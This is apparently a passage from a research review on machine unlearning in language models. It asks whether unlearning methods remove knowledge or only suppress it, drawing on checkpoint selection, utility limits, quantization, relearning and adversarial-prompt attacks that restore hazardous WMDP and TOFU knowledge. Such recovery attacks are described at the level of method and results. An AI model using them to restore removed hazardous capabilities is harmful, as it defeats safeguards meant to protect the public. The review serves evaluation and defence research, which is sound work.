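The score $S$ that Che and colleagues used can help check for a bias across methods. Before the attacks, the eight chosen checkpoints had accuracies between 24 and 32 percent, and that spread can shift $S$ by less than 0.2. Differences in utility can shift it by more than 0.8, so ranking the methods by $S$ is close to picking the highest utility among edits that have already passed.

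The two highest-scoring methods, RR and ELM, recovered to 66 and 71 percent, while the most resistant method, TAR, scored lowest. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between $S$ and accuracy after the strongest tampering attack is 0.44, so higher-scoring edits tended to be shallower. This is the direction expected from the selection argument, but the result depends mostly on TAR, without which the correlation falls to 0.16.

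Che and colleagues reasonably call TAR's robustness unremarkable, because a model that cannot write fluently is of little use, so a utility requirement should exclude TAR. Selecting on utility and forget scores is a problem for developers only if it also leads them to pass over deep edits that leave the model usable.

An experiment by Xiao, Xu and colleagues shows that selecting on utility and forget scores can favor the shallowest edit. They ran three versions of their method that exclude the same number of directions from the forget loss. The first excludes the most-used directions, the second the next most-used group, and the third random ones.

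| Directions left out of the forget loss | MMLU, cyber run (%) | Cyber accuracy before and after attack (%) | MMLU, biology run (%) | Biology accuracy before and after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-used | 64.7 | 25.9, 31.6 | 64.5 | 22.8, 26.4 |
| Next group down | 65.1 | 19.6, 36.9 | 64.6 | 22.5, 29.3 |
| Random | 65.2 | 19.9, 37.6 | 64.8 | 21.6, 29.7 |

On both subjects, the version that excludes the most-used directions is the deepest, but it has the lowest MMLU accuracy and the highest accuracy on the forget questions. A developer would reject it whether they chose by utility or by the lowest forget score. The differences in MMLU are too small to mean much, so premises about how much utility a deeper edit loses hardly matter here. Choosing the lowest forget score by itself favors a shallower edit. Scores of 19.6 and 19.9 percent are below chance, so a developer who aimed for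 25 percent on the cybersecurity questions, instead of the lowest score possible, would have chosen the deepest version.

When Dorna and colleagues rank methods on forgetting and utility alone, GradDiff comes first, which shows that a combined score can reward too much forgetting. When they also count similarity to the retain-only reference, SimNPO moves from sixth place to first. SimNPO loses no utility, and its forget score of 0.32 almost matches the reference's 0.31. To equal GradDiff's harmonic mean of 0.87 without losing any utility, a model would need a forget score of about 0.77, far above the reference's. Dorna and colleagues conclude that it is crucial to detect when a model has returned to its default behavior and to stop there.

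This is a counterexample to the claim that selection always favors the smallest change in behavior, but it doesn't show that selection favors depth, because a model can overshoot every forget metric and still be easy to restore. GradDiff forgot more than the reference by the scores Dorna and colleagues used, yet in the two WMDP studies, attacks restored most of the hazardous knowledge it had suppressed.

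Selecting on utility alone has the opposite problem. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) tests whether training image classifiers on slightly altered data can make them forget. The best checkpoint from its direct approach classified 94.53 percent of test pictures correctly, slightly more than a retrained classifier, but it still recognized every picture in the forget set. Settings that better separated the forget pictures from the retained ones substantially lowered test accuracy. This is evidence that forgetting conflicts with utility, but not that depth does, because the forget scores were measured before any attack.

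Rules that select for closeness to a target behave differently again. In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2026) looked back through the checkpoints of two unlearning runs on CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random tenth of the training images, and the method trained the classifier to give them random labels. For each checkpoint, they measured how far its accuracy was from a retrained classifier's on the forget, retain and test images, and averaged the three gaps.

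In the 15-epoch run, the model forgot too little, and no earlier checkpoint was better than the last. In the 20-epoch run, it forgot too much, and some earlier checkpoints were better, the best with an average gap of 1.04 percentage points. So looking back through a run helps only if it has overshot. Before a run reaches its target, selecting for closeness to that target favors the latest checkpoint, which is the opposite of the bias toward early stopping. Shi and Wang didn't try to restore the forgotten pictures' influence, so we can't tell from their experiment which checkpoint had the deepest edit.

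They also point out that different forget examples have different best stopping times, and argue that no single checkpoint is likely to suit them all. Their theorem implies that a run of 10 epochs with 100 forget examples would require about $3 \times 10^{99}$ models for a 95 percent chance of forgetting every example optimally. The formula matches a calculation that treats each example's best epoch as an independent random draw. Under that assumption, even two examples would require 29 models. Examples from one forget set are probably forgotten at more similar times, and missing the best epoch by one may not matter much, so the $3 \times 10^{99}$ figure is not meaningful.

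A forget score is usually an average over the facts to be forgotten, so a developer who stops training as soon as the score passes the test may keep a checkpoint that has barely forgotten some of them.

Early stopping also cannot explain every shallow edit. Xiao, Xu and colleagues ended each run when WikiText loss reached a limit, which they set separately for each method so that accuracy on the forget questions would approach guessing. The limits for GradDiff and NPO allowed far more damage than those for the methods that resisted the attack. GradDiff and NPO still produced shallow edits despite this large loss of utility, as one would expect if the forget objective itself stops adding depth.

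## How much do utility limits shrink the change to the weights?

Developers protect utility during training as well as when they choose a checkpoint. They use small learning rates, add a retain term, or train only a low-rank adapter. If these precautions barely change the weights, the edit may be easy to undo whichever checkpoint the developer picks.

The learning rates are much smaller than in ordinary training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that MUSE uses a peak of 10⁻⁵ and TOFU uses peaks between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The AdamW optimizer changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At 10⁻⁵, 100 steps therefore move a weight by about 0.001 if they all go in the same direction, and by less if they partly cancel.

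A retain term reduces the movement further. On Chen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, GradDiff moved the weights a distance of 0.57, about a third less than gradient ascent did. Spread evenly over about 1.2 billion weights, that is a change of only 0.000016 per weight.

Adapters limit the pattern of the change rather than its size. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, but every entry of the large matrix can still change by any amount. Practitioners also tend to train adapters with higher learning rates, so the total change can be larger than in full training.

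### What rounding does to an unlearned model

Zhang and colleagues provided the first direct evidence that these small changes make unlearning fragile. They used gradient ascent and NPO to unlearn the MUSE datasets, running each method alone, with an ordinary retain loss, and with a KL term. They then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits (quantization) without further training. The table gives their News scores at full precision, then at 4 bits.

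| Model (MUSE News) | Verbatim, forget set | Questions, forget set | Questions, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4, 34.2 | 63.9, 54.4 | 55.2, 48.2 |
| Retain-only reference | 20.8, 18.5 | 33.1, 36.0 | 55.0, 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0, 25.0 | 28.9, 50.1 | 34.2, 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 14.1, 33.8 | 27.1, 50.9 | 23.1, 45.8 |
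| NPO | 0.0, 16.2 | 0.0, 25.4 | 0.0, 27.9 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3, 33.2 | 46.1, 51.4 | 38.6, 48.2 |
| NPO with KL term | 16.6, 34.1 | 36.6, 53.7 | 33.3, 48.8 |

After rounding, the models trained with a retain or KL term score almost the same as the rounded original, except that GradDiff's verbatim score stays somewhat lower. Rounding raises their retain scores, although it lowers the original model's, so it undoes much of the damage from unlearning as well as the forgetting. Plain gradient ascent is an exception only because it leaves the model too badly damaged to answer anything at either precision.

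The scores hardly changed at 8 bits. Two more elaborate 4-bit schemes, GPTQ and AWQ, gave about the same News results as simple rounding. Zhang and colleagues also tried RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people. There, 4-bit rounding raised the question score of the model unlearned with gradient ascent from 27.6 to 49.3, compared with 76.4 for the original model.

They report that methods with a utility constraint retain 21 percent of the forget-set knowledge on average at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. The published News and Books scores give similar averages, 23 percent at full precision and 86 percent at 4 bits, when each forget score is divided by the original model's score at the same precision. The paper also includes a second set of full-precision scores for the Books runs, which would raise the 23 percent to 28 percent.

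The choice of baseline matters more than these discrepancies. Rounding also makes the original model worse, and the rounded unlearned models retain only 62 percent of its full-precision scores. By the same calculation as the 23 and 86 percent, even the retain-only reference "retains" 38 percent before rounding and 50 percent after, because of ordinary shared words. Rounding therefore moves the unlearned models from below the reference to well above it. This is clear evidence of suppression, but not all of the 83 percent is recovered knowledge.

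### Why small changes disappear

Rounding maps each weight $w$ to the nearest of a few allowed values,

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between neighboring values. Suppose the weights in a group lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Four bits allow 16 values, about 0.027 apart. If unlearning changes a weight by 0.001, the rounded value changes only if the weight crosses the boundary between two intervals. For a weight at a random position in its interval, the probability is 0.001/0.027, or about 4 percent. The other 96 percent of weights round to exactly the same values as before unlearning.

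Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.0016 apart, so the same change alters the rounded value about 64 percent of the time. The 0.000016 change from the GradDiff example would alter it about 0.06 percent of the time at 4 bits and 1 percent at 8 bits.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original, so it still has the knowledge. They write that a change must exceed the whole step to have any effect, but this is too strict, because even a tiny change can move a weight across a nearby boundary. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a probabilistic version of the same argument, in which a change smaller than half a step often leaves a weight in its old interval.

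The number of unchanged weights can't be the full explanation, though. A weight that crosses a rounding boundary jumps by a whole step of 0.027, so the average change over many weights is still about 0.001. Rounding replaces a small shift in every weight with a large jump in a few, which makes the edit noisier but no smaller on average. Whether the model still forgets then depends on how much noise the edit can withstand. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) similarly treats rounding as a perturbation of the weights and attributes the recovery to sharpness, meaning that the loss changes quickly when the weights move a little.

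### Making the change larger

To make larger changes to the weights, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁴, ten times their usual value, but this damaged the model when they updated all the weights. To limit the damage, their method, SURE, updates only the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set, such as particular attention heads or feed-forward blocks. In the main experiments, these were the top 1 to 10 percent.

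For NPO with a retain loss, SURE lowered the 4-bit verbatim score on Books from 66.0 to 0.0, but it also lowered the full-precision retain score from 57.0 to 46.1. With GradDiff, SURE raised the retain score from 44.2 to 49.3 but lowered the score on general trivia questions from 6.7 to 0. A utility floor based only on the retain set would not have detected that drop. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

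Adapters are another way to make larger changes. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) trains adapters at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above, merges them into the model, and then rounds it. The best result came from gradient ascent with a KL term on Books, where full training left a question score of 34.6 on the forget set and the adapter reduced it to 0. The retain score was 62 in both cases, so the extra forgetting did not measurably reduce utility. At 4 bits the forget score stayed at 0, but the retain score fell to 50.3. On News, the same combination barely forgot anything, with a verbatim score of 52.3 compared with 56.9 for the original model.

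The same experiments also cast some doubt on how general the rounding problem is. Abitante and colleagues say that full training produces changes too small to survive 4-bit rounding, but in their full-training runs the forget scores mostly fall at 4 bits. In many of those runs, the model had forgotten so little that there was hardly anything to recover. That doesn't explain the GradDiff result on Books, where the verbatim score was 0 at both precisions, whereas in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues it rose from 0 to 17.9. The two teams used different base models for Books, which may explain some of the difference.

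### Whether newer methods survive rounding

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, concentrate the change in a few layers. Their method, FOM-UL, gives each layer $\ell$ the score

$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \rVert_2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\theta^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's weights and $\varepsilon$ again prevents division by zero. A high score means that changing the layer affects the forget loss much more than the retain loss. FOM-UL trains the highest-scoring layers and adds another if the model still reproduces too much of the forget set.

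On Llama 3.2 1B, with TOFU's world-facts questions, the original model scored 5.80 on a memorization scale from 0 to 10. After unlearning with FOM-UL, it scored 1.24 at full precision, 2.04 at 8 bits and 2.44 at 4 bits. SURE combined with NPO scored 1.60 at full precision and 2.42 at 4 bits, so FOM-UL no longer had an advantage in forgetting at 4 bits. FOM-UL still had higher utility, at 2.04 compared with 1.80.

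These numbers need independent confirmation. Ranjan and colleagues report identical scores for the original Llama model on four different datasets, which is hard to explain. Their GradDiff model also scores 5.94 at 4 bits, higher than the original model scored before unlearning.

Two other methods hold up fairly well. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's internal representations of the forget text, finds no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding reduces utility somewhat. MASC's question score on News rose by 9.4 points at 4 bits. Di Gennaro and colleagues also rounded the retain-only reference, and its score rose by 2.8 points even though it had no forgotten knowledge to recover, so a small rise after rounding is weak evidence of suppression.

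Newer methods can survive rounding, at least in their developers' tests. RMU did not when Zhang and colleagues tested it on Books. Rounding raised its question score from 0 to 29.3 on the forget set and from 0 to 41.8 on the retain set. A model that survives rounding may still be vulnerable to a relearning attack.

### Does a looser limit buy depth?

If utility limits keep edits shallow, allowing more damage to utility should make them deeper. RMU on Books and plain NPO on News are early signs that it may not. Both models had a retain score of 0 at full precision, yet rounding the weights alone restored a good part of the forgotten material.

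In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this more directly with a relearning attack. They first applied unlearning to Llama 3 8B to remove a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. For the attack, they trained the model on 628 of these facts and tested it on the other 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions.

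The experiment covered GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers. To compare them, Deeb and Roger calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same attack}},$$

using only the held-out facts. In their main results, they considered only runs that lost at most 5 percent of the original retain accuracy. For knowledge from pretraining (dates of events, academic questions and hazardous topics from WMDP), every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent.

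The questions have four options, so a model that only guessed would still get some right. If the original model scored 80 percent, guessing would give a recovery rate of 31 percent, so zero isn't the right target. A rate of 88 percent is still far above what guessing could explain.

Deeb and Roger then repeated the comparison, allowing retain accuracy to fall by up to 10, 30 or 100 percent. On the event dates, they also varied RMU's retain weight from 1,000 down to 0. At the strongest settings, retain accuracy fell to 25 percent, the level of guessing, but accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after the attack. Removing the retain loss often made no difference. They conclude that the need to preserve other knowledge does not explain why these methods fail to remove information.

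This is the best available evidence against the idea that a looser utility limit makes an edit deeper. It covers three methods, none of which is NPO. Deeb and Roger loosened the limit by changing the weight of the retain loss, so their results don't show what more training steps would do.

Their results were quite different when they fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people and then unlearned them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but GradDiff and training on wrong answers stayed below 35 percent, even under the 5 percent limit. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same attack. If the original model answered nearly every question, the two methods came close to removing the facts with little loss of utility.

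Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse, and warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may overstate a method's robustness. The result comes from a single dataset and is delicate. The attack did recover the information in an earlier version of the dataset, where a few names appeared twice with different birth years. Attacks by Chen and colleagues on TOFU models also show that fine-tuned facts are not always easy to remove.

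To check that the attack can find hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still contained it. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35 percent, and the attack quickly restored it to 83 percent.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested one configuration of each method, chosen for a large drop in forget accuracy and a small loss on MMLU, and did not repeat the test at looser limits. It then tried to recover the knowledge with adversarial prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. RMU and SimNPO lost similar amounts of utility when unlearning biology on Llama 3 8B, with MMLU accuracy falling from 60.1 percent to 40.2 percent and 37.1 percent respectively. But the strongest attack raised accuracy on the hazardous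 questions from 25.0 to 28.1 percent for RMU and from 26.1 to 60.1 percent for SimNPO. Across the five methods tested on that model, the rank correlation between MMLU accuracy and accuracy after the strongest attack is zero.

On a second model, Zephyr-7B, RMU had the lowest accuracy on the hazardous biology questions after the strongest attack, 36.4 percent. It also kept the most MMLU accuracy, 57.6 percent compared with 58.7 percent originally. But Diamant and colleagues found that its accuracy on harmless questions close to the forgotten topics fell from 98 to 47 percent. The model would still have met a floor of 95 percent of its original MMLU score, so a limit that looks strict can allow a lot of damage in areas the benchmark barely covers.

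In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) also chose settings by forgetting and utility, and ran the relearning attack only on the final choice. Their best method edits the feed-forward layers and the token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy after relearning was 35 percent, compared with 70 to 76 percent for earlier methods. Adding the embedding edit to the feed-forward edit raised MMLU accuracy from 58.7 to 60.4 percent, so this gain in depth did not require a looser utility limit.

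## Does running the same objective longer turn suppression into removal?

A developer who wants a deeper edit could train for more epochs with the same loss. Yin and colleagues make the strongest case that this fails. They argue that training with a forget loss and a retain term settles at a point where the model still favors the forgotten answers more than the retain-only reference does, and that further training does not change this.

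They tested fourteen methods, including GradDiff, RMU, NPO, SimNPO and seven NPO variants designed to resist relearning. The task was to make Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters forget 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. In the main attack, they trained a small adapter on 20 forget examples and measured ROUGE-L on other forget examples.

### The margin gap

The answer margin compares the correct next token $y_t$ with its strongest rival:

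$$m_\theta(t) = \log p_\theta(y_t) - \log \max_{v \neq y_t} p_\theta(v).$$

Both probabilities are the model's predictions given the question and the correct answer up to position $t$. The margin is positive when the correct token is the model's first choice. Yin and colleagues measure the margin at one position per answer, where the model is least certain of the next token, because even the reference can predict most of the other words. The margin gap is the unlearned model's average margin on the forget set minus the reference's average.

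Suppose an unlearned model has to continue "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of". It gives the true answer, "Historical", a probability of 0.08 and "Romance" 0.40, so its margin is log(0.08/0.40) = −1.6. The reference model gives them 0.01 and 0.50, a margin of −3.9. Both models would answer "Romance", but the margins differ by 2.3, so the ratio of the true answer's probability to that of "Romance" is ten times as high in the unlearned model.

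The gap was positive in 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, where the gap was about −0.5 and utility had collapsed to 0.001. The table shows eight of the methods on the 1-billion-parameter model. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, CRNPO is one of the hardened NPO variants, and UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the correct token's logit lowered.

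| Method | Margin gap | Extraction strength before attack | Model utility before attack | ROUGE-L after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.68 | 0.122 | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| NPO | 1.98 | 0.095 | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| RMU | 2.79 | 0.062 | 0.571 | 0.471 |
| PDU | 2.89 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.428 |
| SimNPO | 3.42 | 0.232 | 0.594 | 0.458 |
| JensUn | 3.45 | 0.680 | 0.582 | 0.447 |
| CRNPO | 3.75 | 0.810 | 0.592 | 0.579 |
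| UNDIAL | 3.87 | 0.220 | 0.574 | 0.381 |

PDU's model has lost all its utility and still has a positive gap, so a damaged model doesn't necessarily fall below the reference. Maini and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L score of 0.36 for a model that had never seen the TOFU data, so NPO's 0.348 may include little recovered knowledge, although the two measurements used different models and scoring code.

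Yin and colleagues report that recovery tends to be higher when the gap is larger, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. But these figures combine results for the fourteen methods with results for the same models after Margin Calibration, the researchers' own repair step. Margin Calibration usually pushes the gap far below zero and lowers recovery. For the original methods alone, the correlations calculated from the published values are 0.60, 0.63 and 0.66.

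Even those figures treat NPO and four of its variants as separate methods, although their results are nearly identical. Keeping only NPO from that group lowers the correlations to 0.21, 0.54 and 0.63. In the table, GradDiff has the smallest gap and UNDIAL the largest, yet GradDiff recovers more than UNDIAL. The gap therefore separates repaired models from unrepaired ones much better than it ranks ordinary methods.

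### Why more epochs might change nothing

Suppose a run minimizes $\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$, a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss. With NPO and similar forget losses, the gradient that lowers a forget token's probability shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. NPO scales the gradient for the whole answer by a single factor, so once a few words become very improbable, the gradient for the rest of the answer shrinks too.

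The retain loss opposes the forget loss. Forget and retain texts share much of their wording, so making the forget text less likely also damages the retain answers, which increases the retain gradient. Training settles where the two gradients cancel. That point depends on the losses and on $\lambda$, but not on the number of training steps.

An invented example shows the effect. Let $r$ again be the log-ratio of a forget text's current probability to its original one. With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose that at each step NPO lowers $r$ by $2\sigma(0.1r)$ and the retain term raises it by $0.01|r|$. Then $r$ reaches −10 after about 15 steps and −20 after about 80, but further training never takes it below −21.3. Cutting the retain weight to a tenth lowers this limit only to about −39.

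Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, so the same retain term would stop it only at −100. If the retain term's effect leveled off below 1 unit per step, the run would never stop.

Nothing in this example requires the resting point to be above the reference. If the reference's value of $r$ were −15, the NPO run would pass it after about 30 steps. Yin and colleagues therefore need a further premise, that the retain term stops the run too soon. They assume that the average log-odds of the correct token, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, stay above some floor at any resting point.

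The rest of the proof is short. No rival can have a probability above $1-p$, so

$$m_\theta(t) \geq \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the Carmen Montenegro example, $p$ is 0.08, so the log-odds are −2.4. The margin must be at least that high, which puts it above the reference's −3.9. If the floor is higher than the reference's average margin, the gap is positive at every resting point.

### Do the measurements show a resting point?

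The theorem depends almost entirely on the floor. For fading losses, Yin and colleagues give a reason to expect a floor but don't derive how high it is. For GradDiff, RMU, PDU and UNDIAL, whose push doesn't fade in the same way, they assume the floor outright. They acknowledge that without this assumption, GradDiff could reach a balance at an arbitrarily low probability.

The fading is also weaker for a single token than the argument suggests. Yin and colleagues bound NPO's push on a token by $2(p/p_0)^\beta$, where $p$ is the token's current probability and $p_0$ is its original probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bound for a token at a hundredth of its original probability is still 1.26, above the full push of 1. Any fading at that stage comes from the combined fall in probability across the answer.

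In 34 of the 42 cases, the log-odds measured in the saved model are above the reference's margin, which proves that the gap is positive without assuming a floor. NPO on the smallest model is not among the 34, because its log-odds of −4.30 are below the reference's margin of −4.01, though its directly measured gap is positive. These measurements cover only the saved models, so they don't establish that a model would have stayed where it was for another ten epochs.

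Yin and colleagues did not vary the training length of any of the fourteen methods. They describe the models as converged, but positive gaps would also be expected if every run had stopped too soon. CRNPO and JensUn had extraction strengths of 0.810 and 0.680, compared with about 0.06 for the reference in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so these two models had barely unlearned anything. The methods' results also sometimes differ more than a common resting point would suggest. On the largest model, even excluding GradDiff, the margins range from −3.62 to 2.49, which is roughly a 450-fold difference in the probability of the correct token relative to its rival.

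Margin Calibration keeps each method's own loss running for 80 more steps while adding new terms. The researchers did not run the original losses alone for those 80 steps as a control. This would have been easy, since the 80 steps with the added terms take only about three minutes on the smallest model.

One variant comes fairly close to that control. Its added forget term is almost inactive, so most of the forgetting pressure comes from the method's own loss, while an extra term protects the retain answers. Post-attack ROUGE-L fell from 0.429 to 0.036 for GradDiff and from 0.447 to 0.026 for JensUn, but only from 0.348 to 0.278 for NPO.

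Yin and colleagues attribute the large drops to GradDiff's and JensUn's own losses. This is in some tension with the claim that more training is no substitute for a new loss, although the extra protection also changes the balance. Average utility across the fourteen methods fell from 0.27 to 0.07, so some of the edits' apparent depth may be damage to the models.

The gap is less informative on real news text. On MUSE News, eleven of thirteen methods ended within about 1.1 of the reference's margin after five epochs. PDU had the largest gap, 5.9, but the lowest ROUGE-L after the attack, 0.007. Yin and colleagues conclude that the measure discriminates less well on long passages. Alternatively, ordinary losses may be able to reach the reference's level on this task, since the attack raised average ROUGE-L only from 0.047 to 0.053. But those scores are so low that many of the models had probably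 stopped giving sensible answers.

### What longer and stronger runs do

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found settings in which forgetting stops being reversible. They call a collapse reversible if brief further training restores performance to about its original level, and irreversible if performance stays low. Irreversible forgetting is a stricter category that also requires performance outside the forget set to stay near its original level.

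Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code in a series of 6 or 100 requests, each starting from the model left by the previous one. The table gives accuracy at predicting tokens after unlearning and then after relearning. The original model scored 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set.

| Method | Learning rate | Requests | Forget accuracy after unlearning, relearning (%) | Retain accuracy after unlearning, relearning (%) |
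|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1, 80.0 | 6.2, 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3, 70.5 | 36.1, 58.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0, 2.1 | 0.0, 1.8 |
| GradDiff | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 3.6, 81.2 | 3.1, 65.1 |
| GradDiff | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 9.7, 2.2 | 2.3, 2.6 |
| NPO with KL term | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 77.6, 83.8 | 64.3, 65.6 |
| NPO with KL term | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 64.3, 60.7 | 55.9, 54.2 |

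At the lower learning rate, even a model that had collapsed recovered almost completely. At the higher rate, gradient ascent was largely reversible after 6 requests but not after 100. The number of requests also mattered when Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B unlearn mathematics at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. After 6 requests with gradient ascent, relearning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, from 0 to 77.8 percent, close to the original 80.1. After 100 requests, the score stayed at 0 despite relearning.

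Longer and stronger runs can therefore cause damage that brief training does not reverse, but the irreversible cases in the table don't look like removal. Relearning includes training on the forget set itself, so even a model that had never seen the text should learn something from it. A model that still predicts only 2 percent of tokens correctly after relearning has lost the ability to model text. None of these cases meets the stricter definition, because retain accuracy also fell.

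GradDiff's collapse also shows that a retain term does not guarantee that training will settle where the model is still usable. NPO with a KL term came closer to what Yin and colleagues predict. It kept most of its accuracy on both sets, and relearning changed little.

However, Xu and colleagues did not isolate training length. Each additional request adds new text to forget, so 100 requests both lengthen the run and enlarge the forget set. The learning rate changes the size of each update.

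Research on image generators has a similar limitation. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short-term forgetting, where a concept returns quickly, from long-term forgetting, where it is slow and difficult to recover. The terms refer to how hard recovery is, not to how long unlearning ran.

In the main comparison, the task was to restore nudity to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had unlearned it. The attack starts from a few example images, works backward to the noise from which the unlearned model could generate them, and blends these results to create more training images. It then trains an adapter on the enlarged set. For a model unlearned with a method called ESD, the attack raised the rate at which a detector found nudity in test images from 20 to 68 percent, relative to the original model. With another method, UCE, it raised the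 rate from 22 to 37 percent.

Those two methods barely affected image quality, but the most resistant ones seriously damaged it. EraseDiff's rate rose only from 0 to 7 percent, but its FID score, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, was about 233, compared with 17 for the original model. The attack improved that score to 59 by repairing some of the general damage. Polowczyk and colleagues compare methods rather than training lengths, so their results show that forgetting can differ in depth, but not that longer training would turn suppression into removal.

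### Recovery at different points in a run

Direct tests of training length are scarce. The clearest is in *Unlearning That Lasts*, where a JensUn model stayed unlearned after 400 training steps but not after 200. The paper also reports a harder attack that retrains the JensUn model on two of five forgotten topics and tests it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 held-out questions correctly after 200 relearning steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000.

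Yin and colleagues classify JensUn's loss as one that fades, so the benefit of doubling the training matters for their argument. It shows that a practical run can end when more training would still deepen the edit. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the 200-step model may not have reached a resting point.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues also attacked checkpoints throughout their runs, as did Che and colleagues, but neither team's published comparisons show how recovery changes during a GradDiff or NPO run.

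Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Erase or Hide?* why the original knowledge might survive a stalled run. They trained 3-billion-parameter models to forget facts about celebrities, then estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the forgotten answer. To do this, they multiplied the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. With most methods, unlearning strengthened the neurons that lower the answer's probability much more than it weakened those that raise it.

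They also decoded the model's intermediate layers to see whether each one favored the correct answer over a random wrong one. Layers 18 to 27 of a GradDiff model favored the correct answer only about 20 percent of the time. A layer with no information about the answer should score about 50 percent, so a score this far below chance suggests that some information remains. Once the opposing neurons have suppressed the answer, a fading loss has little gradient left to weaken the neurons that support it.

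Yang and colleagues stopped each run as soon as forget accuracy reached 33 percent, the chance level with three options, and used the lowest learning rate that could reach it. The experiments don't test what happens if training continues past that point, so the results may describe shallow edits that the stopping rule helped produce.

The optimizer can matter as well as the loss. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares AdamW, which scales the update to each weight separately, with SOAP, which accounts for the structure of each weight matrix. With the same forget objectives, models trained with SOAP had lower extraction strength at the end of a relearning attack than those trained with AdamW. Models trained with NPO and SOAP stayed close to the retain-only reference throughout the attack.

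This result is compatible with the idea that runs settle, because a loss can have several points where they could do so. But it is evidence against treating the depth of an edit as a property of the objective alone. The comparison may be somewhat confounded, because the relearning attack may also have used a different optimizer for each group.

### What a stall would mean for early stopping

If an NPO run with a retain term converges while the knowledge is still recoverable, early stopping can't be the only cause of shallow edits. In that case, removing the stopping rule would use more computation and produce much the same model. Selecting a later checkpoint would help only if the run had not yet converged, as seems true of JensUn at 200 steps.

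Stopping matters more for GradDiff because the push from its forget term doesn't fade. Unless the retain term counteracts it, the damage continues until the developer ends the run. Training longer could in principle produce a deeper edit, but the collapsed GradDiff models in Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the model may become useless before the knowledge is gone.

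## Can unlearning go deeper while the rest of the model is protected?

Training longer with the same loss often stops making progress or ruins the model, so researchers have looked for other ways to deepen an edit. Margin Calibration trains an unlearned model a little further with an extra forget term. JensUn uses a loss that developers can train with for longer without ruining the model. UNDO deliberately damages the whole network and then repairs it.

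### Margin Calibration

Yin and colleagues designed Margin Calibration to close the margin gap, the amount by which an unlearned model favors the forgotten answers more than the retain-only reference does. The margin is a difference between two log-probabilities. These share a normalizing term, which cancels, so the margin is also the difference between two logits:

$$m_\theta(t) = z(y_t) - \max_{v \neq y_t} z(v).$$

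Lowering the correct token's logit by one unit lowers the margin by one unit, however improbable the token already is. NPO's push fades as the answer becomes improbable, but a loss that depends on the margin avoids this. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the added forget term is

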